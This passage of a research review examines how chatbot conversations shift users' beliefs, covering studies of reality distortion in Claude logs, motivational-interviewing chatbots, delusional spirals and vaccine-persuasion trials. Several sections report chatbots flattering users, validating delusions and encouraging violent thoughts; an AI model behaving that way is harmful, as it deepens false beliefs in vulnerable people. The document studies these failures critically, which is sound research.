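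The study screened conversations in two stages, like the cascades above. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233, or about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those. The researchers used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built to find patterns across large numbers of conversations without people reading them.

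Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same level for 74% of the 350 labels and was within one level for 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe."

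Fifty conversations are also too few to check a rate as low as 0.076%, or about 1,140 of the sampled conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, it would have produced about 550 false cases, nearly half of the total. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from zero. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

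A larger test of the first stage used 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The first stage removed 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. But it removed 78% of all conversations in this test, compared with 93% in the main study, so its miss rate on ordinary traffic may be different.

### Potential and actual changes of belief

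A reader of a transcript can see whether an AI confirmed a delusion, but often can't tell whether the user came to believe it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for reality distortion. When that potential was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, and they found it in 0.048% of all conversations.

A case counted only if the belief was false or unfounded and the user either showed explicitly that they had adopted it or become more certain of it, or had acted on it. "I'm convinced now" could count, but "That makes sense" could not. If the evidence was unclear, the answer was "unknown." These rules include strengthened beliefs as well as newly adopted ones, but they leave out every shift towards a true belief. They would also miss the job user, because leaving her job is a choice, which can't be true or false, and she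 never says she has changed her mind.

Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound because many users never report what they came to believe. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could inflate the figure. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for refining the model's instructions. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. This shows that false alarms were rare as a share of all conversations, but they could still make up much of the 0.048%, which is only about 720 conversations.

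The AI most often distorted reality by validating what the user already suspected. In most groups of similar conversations, the potential for distortion grew as users built on the AI's agreement. This looks like reinforcement, but transcripts can't show how far these users would have gone without the AI.

Among conversations that users rated, those with signs of actual reality distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. An operator who looked for harm only in complaints would therefore miss many of them.

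### Opinion movement in open chat logs

In *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, an Australian conference paper, Sarma and Rajan estimated how far each user's opinion moved from one message to the next. They did this by converting messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. According to the abstract, they analyzed about 1.8 million exchanges between some 400,000 users and 35 language models, taken from four public datasets.

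Researchers report that chatbots consistently shift users' opinions, that the shifts tend to be larger when the chatbot's answers are emotionally positive, and that users rarely copy the chatbot's vocabulary. They also find that individuals' opinions become more varied while opinions overall settle into fewer clusters. In more than half of the longer conversations, opinions moved back and forth.

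The abstract mentions no control group and no ratings from users, so it gives little reason to attribute the movement to the chatbots or even to call it a change of opinion. Embeddings also change when a user moves to another part of the topic. Someone who asks about the drawbacks of immigration and then about its benefits may have held the same view throughout. Sarma and Rajan used a subset of political conversations to confirm their results, but that wouldn't remove this problem.

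Random error alone could also explain the back-and-forth movement. Five estimates of an unchanging opinion, each with independent random error, will reverse direction at least once 98% of the time. To show that the opinions themselves changed, the researchers would need to find more reversals, or larger ones, than their method finds among users whose opinions are known to have stayed the same.

### What tracking one person requires

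Small shifts could add up over weeks, but privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining one conversation at a time. To follow the job user from January to March, an operator would need to store the exact wording of the proposition, a dated estimate of her stance after each conversation, and an identifier that links the conversations.

Storing only the estimates would reveal less than storing the conversations, but it would make errors hard to find. Suppose one version of the detector scores a user at 40 in January and an updated version scores her at 57 in March. The new version might give higher scores to the same text. To find out, the operator would have to run it on the January conversation, which is possible only if the text still exists.

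Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends over a year using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude's behaviour, users' behaviour or the mix of people giving feedback had changed.

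A record of someone's changing views on politics, health or their marriage would be sensitive even without the original text. If it also included the messages that came before each change, a manipulative system could use it to learn which arguments persuade them.

Aggregate statistics avoid keeping a record on each person, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Researchers could also recruit volunteers who agree to have their conversations linked and to rate their own beliefs occasionally. Volunteers may use a chatbot differently when they know they are being studied, but their ratings would let researchers measure how many shifts a detector misses in everyday use.

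## Counselling conversations

A smoker who talks to a counsellor usually hopes the conversation will change her view. If she rates "I can stop smoking" 30 before the session and 50 after it, a detector that flags the 20-point shift has probably found a session that worked. A detected shift in counselling is therefore not a warning in itself, and the lack of one may mean the session didn't help.

### Change talk and sustain talk

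Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a behaviour such as smoking or drinking. The counsellor asks open questions, affirms the client's efforts and rephrases the client's statements, but avoids arguing for the change. The theory, according to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, is that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

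Researchers test the theory by coding what the client says. Statements in favour of the change count as change talk, statements in favour of carrying on as before count as sustain talk, and everything else is neutral. Coders split each turn into utterances of one complete thought each, because an ambivalent client often gives both sides in a single turn. In this invented example, a counsellor asks a smoker what would be different if she stopped, and her answer has three parts.

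| Client's utterance | Code |
|---|---|
| "I'd have more money." | Change talk |
| "But I'd be climbing the walls by the evening." | Sustain talk |
| "I did manage four days in March." | Change talk if she means that she can do it, sustain talk if she means that she failed |

The usual summary score is the number of change-talk utterances as a share of all change-talk and sustain-talk utterances. Her answer scores 67% or 33%, depending on the code for the third utterance. A single label for the whole turn would probably be "undecided," which would make her look the same as a client with no strong feelings either way.

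*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a finer scheme that sorts change talk into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment, and scores the strength of each statement from −5 to +5. These categories concern different claims. A smoker can be sure she should stop and also sure she can't, so a detector that adds up all her change talk doesn't measure her belief in any one claim.

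### Ten therapists and 133 demonstrations

Real counselling sessions are private, so the main public dataset, AnnoMI, consists of demonstrations from YouTube and Vimeo. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) describes 133 conversations, 110 showing good motivational interviewing and 23 showing bad. Ten experienced practitioners coded them. Six of the practitioners later answered a survey, and four of those six agreed at least somewhat that the clients resembled real ones.

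All ten practitioners coded the same seven conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement about the type of client talk in individual utterances was moderate or better, which on the researchers' scale means a kappa above 0.40. Agreement about how many change-talk and sustain-talk utterances each conversation contained was around 0.9. That figure can be high even when coders disagree about individual utterances, because two coders can count the same number while choosing different utterances, and long conversations tend to contain more of both types. The 0.9 is also the reliability of an average over ten coders. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, it corresponds to about 0.47 for one coder working alone, and a single coder labelled each of the other 126 conversations.

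In the good demonstrations, change talk and sustain talk were about equally common at the start. By the end, change talk made up about 40% of client utterances and sustain talk about 7%. In the bad demonstrations, sustain talk rose to just over 40% around the middle, then fell to 12% while change talk rose to 30%. A detector that looked only at the end would find that clients favoured change in both sets. The researchers suggest that some clients of bad counsellors may say things like "Yeah, maybe" just to get the session over with.

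These patterns also partly reflect what the people who made the videos think a session should look like. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) classes AnnoMI as "semi-real" because the conversations are staged, and notes that many of them don't begin with a client in acute distress. A detector that works on AnnoMI may therefore do worse with someone in acute distress.

Language models can code client utterances roughly as consistently as people do, at least in short typed conversations about smoking. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o split transcripts into utterances and code each one after reading up to five earlier turns. On ten transcripts with 241 client utterances, its agreement with two expert clinicians, measured by kappa, was 0.63 and 0.69. Kappas between all pairs of coders, across client and counsellor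 codes, ranged from 0.55 to 0.81.

Agreement depends on a shared definition, but this study's definition of change talk wasn't entirely consistent. The paper counts contemplating a change as change talk, but its instructions to GPT-4o give "I've been thinking about making changes" as an example of neutral talk. Ambivalent smokers probably say things like that often, so moving this example to another category could noticeably alter the share of change talk.

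### Whether client talk predicts behaviour

Counsellors care about change talk because they expect it to lead to change. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The long view of meta-analysis*, which combined 36 studies covering 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises the results. The amount of change talk did not predict whether clients later changed their behaviour, but the share of change talk did. More sustain talk went with slightly worse outcomes.

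Clients can rank differently by the amount of change talk than by its share. Suppose one client produces 20 change-talk and 20 sustain-talk utterances, and another produces 10 and 2. The first has twice as much change talk, but the second has a higher share (83% compared with 50%) and, based on Magill and colleagues' results, better prospects. A detector that searches only for signs of agreement would wrongly rank the first client higher.

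Skilled counselling was also associated with more change talk and more sustain talk, which contradicts the theory that it should reduce sustain talk. One possible reason is that open questions invite clients to say whatever is on their minds, including their doubts.

Sustain talk seems to be a more dependable signal than change talk. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports that it mattered more in a trial of treatment for harmful drinking in Goa, India. In a study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents, statements about not wanting to change or not being able to were rare but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later, while statements of commitment predicted nothing. Saying "I can't" may be more informative because it risks disappointing the counsellor, whereas agreeing with her is easy. But these are correlations, and the adolescents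 who said they couldn't stop may have had the most severe problems and known it.

### When the client follows the question

What clients say depends heavily on what the counsellor has just asked. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia. After questions about not taking medication, 58% of patients' statements were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. After questions that covered both sides, the figures were 19% and 36%.

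With those percentages, a patient whose view never changes could appear to shift substantially. Suppose a counsellor asks ten questions about not taking medication in the first half of a session and ten two-sided questions in the second, and the patient replies to each with one statement. On average, the first half would contain 5.8 sustain-talk and 0.8 change-talk statements, and the second would contain 1.9 and 3.6. The share of change talk would rise from 12% to 65%. A fair comparison of two points in a session therefore needs similar questions at both. However, counsellors also choose their questions in response to what the patient has said, so the questions do not account for all of the difference between the percentages.

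Short replies make the problem worse. In a sample conversation from Ali and colleagues' study, the chatbot asks a smoker how she would feel about walking more as part of the change, and she types "that would be good." A coder has to read the chatbot's question to interpret this reply, and may then credit her with a motive that the chatbot put into words, when she may just like walking.

### MIBot and 106 smokers

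Ali and colleagues built MIBot, a chatbot that runs GPT-4o with instructions they refined with experts in motivational interviewing. They tested it on 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. The participants rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to quit, how confident they were that they would succeed, and how ready they were to start quitting. They used these scales, called readiness rulers, before the chat, immediately after it and a week later.

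| Ruler | Before | After | One week later | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

Confidence was the main measure because earlier research found it to be the best predictor of quitting. It rose for about 60% of participants, stayed the same for 28% and fell for the rest. The three rulers also show that the choice of proposition matters, because a detector that tracked "I am ready to start now" would have found no reliable change in the same people.

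The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise in confidence MIBot caused. Regression to the mean is a particular concern because the researchers chose participants from 159 candidates mainly for their low confidence. If the candidates' average confidence was 4.5, and ratings a week apart had a correlation of 0.7, the selected group's confidence would have risen by about 0.5 points without any chat. Under those assumptions, a good part of the 1.7-point rise could remain in a comparison with a control group. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have given the answers they thought would earn them their payment.

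Ali and colleagues compare the result with rises of 1.3 points for an earlier, partly scripted version of MIBot and 2.5 points for people who had five sessions with human counsellors over ten weeks. Neither comparison replaces a control group, because different people took part at different times. The researchers plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital programme.

The participants' talk was consistent with their ratings. On average, 59% of their change and sustain talk was change talk, compared with 53% in a set of good demonstrations and 23% in a set of bad ones. But MIBot's design favours this result. It is instructed to watch for an increase in change talk before it moves on to planning, and a second copy of GPT-4o checks each reply and has it rewritten if it openly encourages the client to keep smoking. A high share of change talk may therefore show that the chatbot is good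 at eliciting it.

The paper reports change talk and ratings as group averages and does not test whether the people with the most change talk gained the most confidence. The researchers have released the transcripts, codes and ratings, so others could run that test. It would be one of the few direct comparisons between what people type to a chatbot and what they report believing a week later.

### Strengthening a belief the user already holds

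When a client is undecided about stopping a behaviour, a counsellor who reflects back her reasons for stopping is deliberately strengthening them. The same technique can strengthen a false belief. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Some believed that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and others that the chatbot was conscious and in danger. The chatbot summarised what the user had written in 36% of its messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%.

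The researchers count these summaries as a form of sycophancy, or excessive agreement, while MIBot's designers consider reflections good practice. To separate the two, a detector has to consider not only the form of a response but also what the chatbot is reflecting and whether it ever brings up opposing evidence.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues developed 28 codes and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. The model marked 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. On a test set of 560 messages, its kappa with the majority view of three human coders was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the coders. But half of that set consisted of messages the model had already flagged. Of the 280 messages chosen at random, it applied a code to 49, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those labels.

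The paper also gives some inconsistent figures. It puts the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged a user's violent thoughts at 17% in one passage and a third in another. It puts the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at both 15 and 19.

The researchers emphasise that their codes describe what happened to these 19 people and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones. They left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that chatbots summarise and flatter just as much in conversations that end well. The codes also can't measure reinforcement directly. Someone who writes about her theory in ten messages on Monday and thirty on Friday may have become more certain of it, or may have had more free time.

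### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same people's logs to estimate how much users and chatbots drive each other's delusional messages. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Each earlier message adds to the influence on the next speaker, and its effect then fades. For a user's message, the prediction has roughly this form:

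$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ is the user's baseline. $z_{CH}$ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and $z_{HH}$ is that of the user's own. Each $\beta$ is the weight on one of these influences. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

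| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on herself | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but about four fifths of that effect was gone a turn later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot goes along with a delusion and whether it can recover afterwards.

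The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but not that they cause them. A sleepless night or an exciting video could make a user write more about her theory for an hour, and the chatbot would write more about it during that hour too.

Labelling errors could create some of the pattern too. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. If a delusional reply from the chatbot made the user's ambiguous "yes, exactly" look delusional, the statistical model would count this labelling error as influence. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as free of error, although human coders judged that about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not. Relabelling a sample of user messages without the chatbot's replies would show how serious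 the problem is, but short answers would be harder to interpret.

### Twenty-seven simulated conversations

Deepening real people's delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so some researchers use simulated users. Liu, Zheng and colleagues created nine personas for a pilot study, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They ran each persona through three conversations of 12 turns. In one, the system periodically intervened to ground the conversation. In another, it received a single safety instruction about the character it should adopt, and in the third there was no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

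Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the single instruction (a difference of 0.03 points), but nine personas are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The judges didn't see the interventions, but the chatbot's style may have revealed them. A classifier that read only the chatbot's messages identified the right condition 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges might therefore have rewarded a cautious tone. More importantly for detecting belief shifts, the scores measure the chatbot's behaviour, so the pilot doesn't show whether a real user's conviction would have grown less. The researchers don't claim that the interventions work clinically.

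### Mood and the first question

People in distress may describe themselves differently from one day to the next without changing their minds. A smoker might rate her confidence at 2 after a terrible week and 5 after a good one, and a friendly chat could lift both her mood and her rating for an hour. In MIBot's follow-up, average confidence barely fell over the following week, which suggests the gain was more than a brief lift in mood. But people who sign up at a low point tend to feel better later anyway, and the follow-up doesn't rule out that explanation. Researchers could check whether confidence changes with mood by asking about mood each time.

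There may also be no neutral way to ask for a first rating. According to AnnoMI, asking clients how confident they are about changing may itself evoke change talk, and the MIBot study used a question of this kind to get its baseline. The counselling had therefore begun, in a small way, before the first message. Wording the question is even harder when the belief is a delusion, because "How sure are you that someone is watching you?" might sound like an accusation to one user and like confirmation to another.

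### Control groups and monitoring for people in distress

Researchers normally estimate a chatbot's influence by using a control conversation, but in a crisis the control can be as hard to justify as the treatment. They can't assign a suicidal user to a chat about cats and dogs, or leave a delusion unchallenged to see how far it goes. Instead, they can compare two responses that clinicians consider equally safe, or compare a new programme with existing care, as the planned MIBot trial will in effect do by using a simpler alternative as the comparison. Such a trial shows which response works better, but not what would have happened to the user without a response.

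Monitoring raises a different problem, because false alarms and missed messages can both hurt someone. Moore, Anthis and colleagues checked by hand every message their model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. An automatic response to all 133 would have wrongly treated 51 messages as violent. Missed messages are harder to count because people use euphemisms, and the stakes are high, as one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

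The two studies of these logs differ somewhat on how to use such a detector. Moore, Anthis and colleagues suggest that crisis workers could review the chats it flags and step in. Mehta and colleagues consider their own labels unfit for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement. They warn that mistakes could stigmatise people or lead to restrictions on their accounts. Religious and joking messages are especially easy to misread. Mehta and colleagues want any system built on their work to include human review and a way for users to contest decisions.

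Human reviewers have to read the messages, which are often the most private a person has written. Mehta and colleagues plan to release only the yes-or-no labels, which protects the people who donated their logs but means outsiders can't check the labels against the text.

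## Health conversations

Many health claims have a best-supported answer, so a researcher can check whether a user's stated belief became more accurate as well as how far it moved. An example is the claim that vaccination prevents most cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV), the sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. Accuracy can't be checked for a belief such as a smoker's confidence that she can quit, which has no correct value.

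If $t$ is the rating that the evidence supports, the gain in accuracy is

$$|b_{\text{pre}} - t| - |b_{\text{post}} - t|.$$

With $t$ at 100, a parent who moves from 30 to 60 gains 30 points of accuracy, and the reverse move loses 30. A large shift can also leave accuracy unchanged. If the evidence on another claim is evenly balanced, so that $t$ is 50, a parent who moves from 20 to 80 is still 30 points from $t$.

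Choosing $t$ is straightforward for a settled fact but harder for a statement like "I should pay for my daughter's vaccination this year," which also depends on what the family can afford. The accuracy of a user's resulting belief doesn't show whether the model manipulated them, because a model that exaggerates the danger of HPV may frighten a parent into a correct belief about the vaccine.

### From the model's message to the user's action

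Suppose a man types that he has had a sudden, severe headache since lunch, and the model replies, "Most headaches are harmless, but one that starts this suddenly needs emergency care today." He may remember only that most headaches are harmless. He may understand the warning but think chatbots tell everyone to go to hospital. He may rate "I need emergency care" at 80 and still plan to wait until morning, or set out for the hospital and turn back because nobody can look after his children.

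The message can change what he understands, then his stated belief, his intention and finally his action. Any of these steps can fail, and some can be skipped. If his wife reads the reply and drives him to hospital, he has acted on the advice even though he still rates the proposition 20.

### What the model named and what people concluded

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the early links with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios that described the symptoms as their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

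The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenarios and answered alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users on the course of action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

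Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between tidy test cases and what patients actually say the "preformulation gap." The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when working alone.

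Users then left many of the relevant conditions the models had suggested off their own lists. In roughly half or more of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the user didn't list one, even assuming that every user who did had got it from the chatbot. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly higher than the rate for the models' suggestions.

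A detector that infers the user's conclusion from the model's message would therefore often be wrong, and could rank chatbots in the wrong order. Command R+ named a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average (the uncertainty ranges overlap). Asking users to restate the advice in their own words would show what they understood, but finding out whether they believed it would take a separate question.

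Simulated patients don't reproduce the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did well in different scenarios than people did. Developers who test a detector only on such dialogues could greatly overestimate how much of the model's writing real users take in.

The participants' symptoms were imaginary, so they had no reason to be frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study recorded participants' conclusions only after the chat, so it can show whether they ended up with the right answer but not how much their beliefs changed.

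### Parents' intentions after three minutes

Vaccine trials test the later links, because researchers can ask parents what they intend to do and then find out whether they did it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada who had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who, as far as they knew, hadn't had it. The parents first rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.

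About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One received no message, and another read government health material for at least three minutes. The other two talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. In one of these groups the model wrote in its usual style, and in the other it wrote no more than three sentences at a time. The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than the no-message group's.

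| Group | Right after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

A rating taken only right after the chat would have made the chatbot look successful and would not have shown how quickly the effect shrank. The second group showed that a page of official text did at least as well. None of the three interventions detectably increased vaccination, donations to an immunisation charity or clicks on a link for booking an appointment.

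Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the written material had more lasting effects than the chatbots, but their evidence for this is weak. At 45 days, the material's effect was statistically significant and the chatbots' effects were not, but direct comparisons between the material and the chatbots showed no significant difference. The lack of an effect on vaccination is also uncertain. For the chatbot with the usual style, the odds of vaccination by day 45 were 1.72 times those of the group without a message, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes both a slight fall in the odds and a tripling.

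Parents in the two chatbot groups were also more likely to leave partway. In those groups, 39 and 33 opened the survey but never gave the main rating, compared with 11 in the group without a message and 9 in the group that read the material. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, but this may not correct for parents who left because the arguments annoyed them.

The later intention scores also partly reflect action, because parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated were scored as 100. This applied to 82 children by day 45. Excluding these families didn't change the conclusions, but a study of the link between intention and action needs to keep the two measures separate.

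### Bookings without more willingness

A larger trial in China found almost the reverse pattern. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with a database of checked information, including where and how to book a vaccination. The other parents received the usual local vaccination promotion.

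| Outcome | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before → after | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |
| High confidence in the vaccine, before → after | 61.4% → 66.5% | 57.8% → 60.3% |
| Correct answers out of ten, before → after | 6.3 → 7.1 | 6.1 → 6.2 |

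Changes in willingness and confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups, but parents with access to the chatbot were almost four times as likely to book or obtain a vaccination. A researcher who measured only willingness and confidence would have concluded that the chatbot did nothing. Accuracy is also worth scoring separately, because parents' answers to the ten questions, six about facts and four about rumours, showed that they had learned something even though they hadn't become measurably more willing.

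One likely explanation is that most parents were willing from the start and needed a price, a place and a prompt. The study could also have missed a change in willingness, because Hou and colleagues counted "willing" and "strongly willing" as the same answer. Their measure would not have recorded a parent moving from "willing" to "strongly willing", which is a clear case of reinforcement.

The effect may have come entirely from reminders rather than from conversations with the chatbot. Coordinators sent parents the chatbot's link every four days, which reminded them of the vaccine even if they never opened it. Parents typically logged in once, and sessions lasted about three minutes. A control group that received equally frequent reminders without a chatbot would separate the effect of the reminders from that of the conversations.

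Most of the 7.1% were also bookings rather than vaccinations. In the chatbot group, 75 girls had an appointment and 17 had been vaccinated, compared with 24 and 1 in the other group. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but only the parents' reports support the bookings. The preferred vaccine was scarce and expensive, and the wait was often six months or more, so many parents may have decided in favour without getting a booking or a vaccination within two weeks.

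The two trials conflict less than their headline results suggest. Sehgal and colleagues' interval for the chatbot in its usual style includes a sizeable increase in vaccination, and the programmes differed in length, reminders and practical help. Hou and colleagues had no group that read official material under the same conditions, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot works better than a leaflet.

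Two trials in Hong Kong followed behaviour for longer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, randomised 374 people aged 65 or over. One group had access to a chatbot that chose videos to suit each person's readiness to be vaccinated, and answered questions from a database. The other received a standard video through a simpler chatbot. Twelve months after the programme ended, 29.4% of the first group and 18.7% of the second had been vaccinated. According to *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, about 68% of South Asian participants who used a chatbot had a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of a control group. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a trial can measure lasting behaviour, but it is little evidence of how persuasive language models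 are, because their chatbot matched keywords instead of generating answers with a language model.

### Objections to measuring short-term attitudes

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that research on correcting false beliefs relies too heavily on randomised trials with a survey before the chat and another soon after it. They accept that trials are good at showing cause and effect and should remain essential, but they object that this design reduces persuasion to a short-term change in one person's attitude and treats the chatbot as a fixed stimulus.

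A chatbot intervention varies between users because each reply depends on what the user has just typed. Wardle and colleagues examined transcripts from the DebunkBot study, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. A one-paragraph prompt had produced about 1.4 million words of argument. Wardle and colleagues think a chatbot trial can control everything except the intervention itself, and that small changes to the prompt might produce a different intervention.

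Wardle and colleagues also want researchers to measure what users think they are talking to. Some participants dismissed the DebunkBot as naive or gullible, and others thought liberals had programmed it. One participant told it they were "sick of talking to a pile of wires." If such impressions determine whether people listen, researchers who measure only attitudes may credit the arguments with an effect that came from trust in the machine. Wardle and colleagues also worry that failed persuasion may have strengthened the beliefs of the people who resisted most.

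Recent health research partly supports the complaint about short-term measures. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, notes that experiments on whether people follow chatbots' medical advice largely measure intentions rather than behaviour. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 adults. Participants reported how prepared they felt for a doctor's appointment immediately after the chat, which does not show whether they asked better questions at the appointment.

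Defenders of trials can reasonably reply that randomisation doesn't require short follow-up. Sehgal and colleagues returned to parents after 45 days, Hou and colleagues checked vaccination records, and Wang and colleagues waited a year. The DebunkBot study is titled *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

Trials can also deal with the problem that the stimulus changes between conversations. A trial can estimate the average effect of giving people access to a chatbot with certain instructions even if no two conversations are alike, just as a trial of counselling doesn't need every counsellor to use the same words. The average can't show whether the effect would hold with a new prompt, model or language. Wardle and colleagues' proposal to test several prompts and disclose them in full would help with that, and a trial could easily include it.

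Researchers need both ratings and transcripts to study whether a chat reinforces users' beliefs. An angry message shows resistance, but the writer may be no more certain than before. Researchers could compare the before-and-after ratings of angry participants with those of similar people in a control group, but the comparison would not be fully random because people reveal their anger only after the chat begins. Reading the transcripts would then suggest why some angry participants became more certain, which ratings can't show.

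### Asking for someone else

People often ask health questions on behalf of a relative. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, gave 14 parents of children in intensive care a chatbot based on GPT-4o, with access to the child's health record. In such a conversation, the chatbot may change a parent's beliefs about the child's illness, but a doctor makes most of the decisions. The chatbot can also draw on test results that the parent never typed, so a labeller who reads only the chat may not know what evidence changed the parent's view.

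Family members also complicate measurement. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one parent may have used the chatbot while the other filled in the survey. The survey would then miss a real shift, or pair one parent's first answer with the other parent's second. The researchers didn't communicate directly with the daughters, whose agreement also matters for vaccination.

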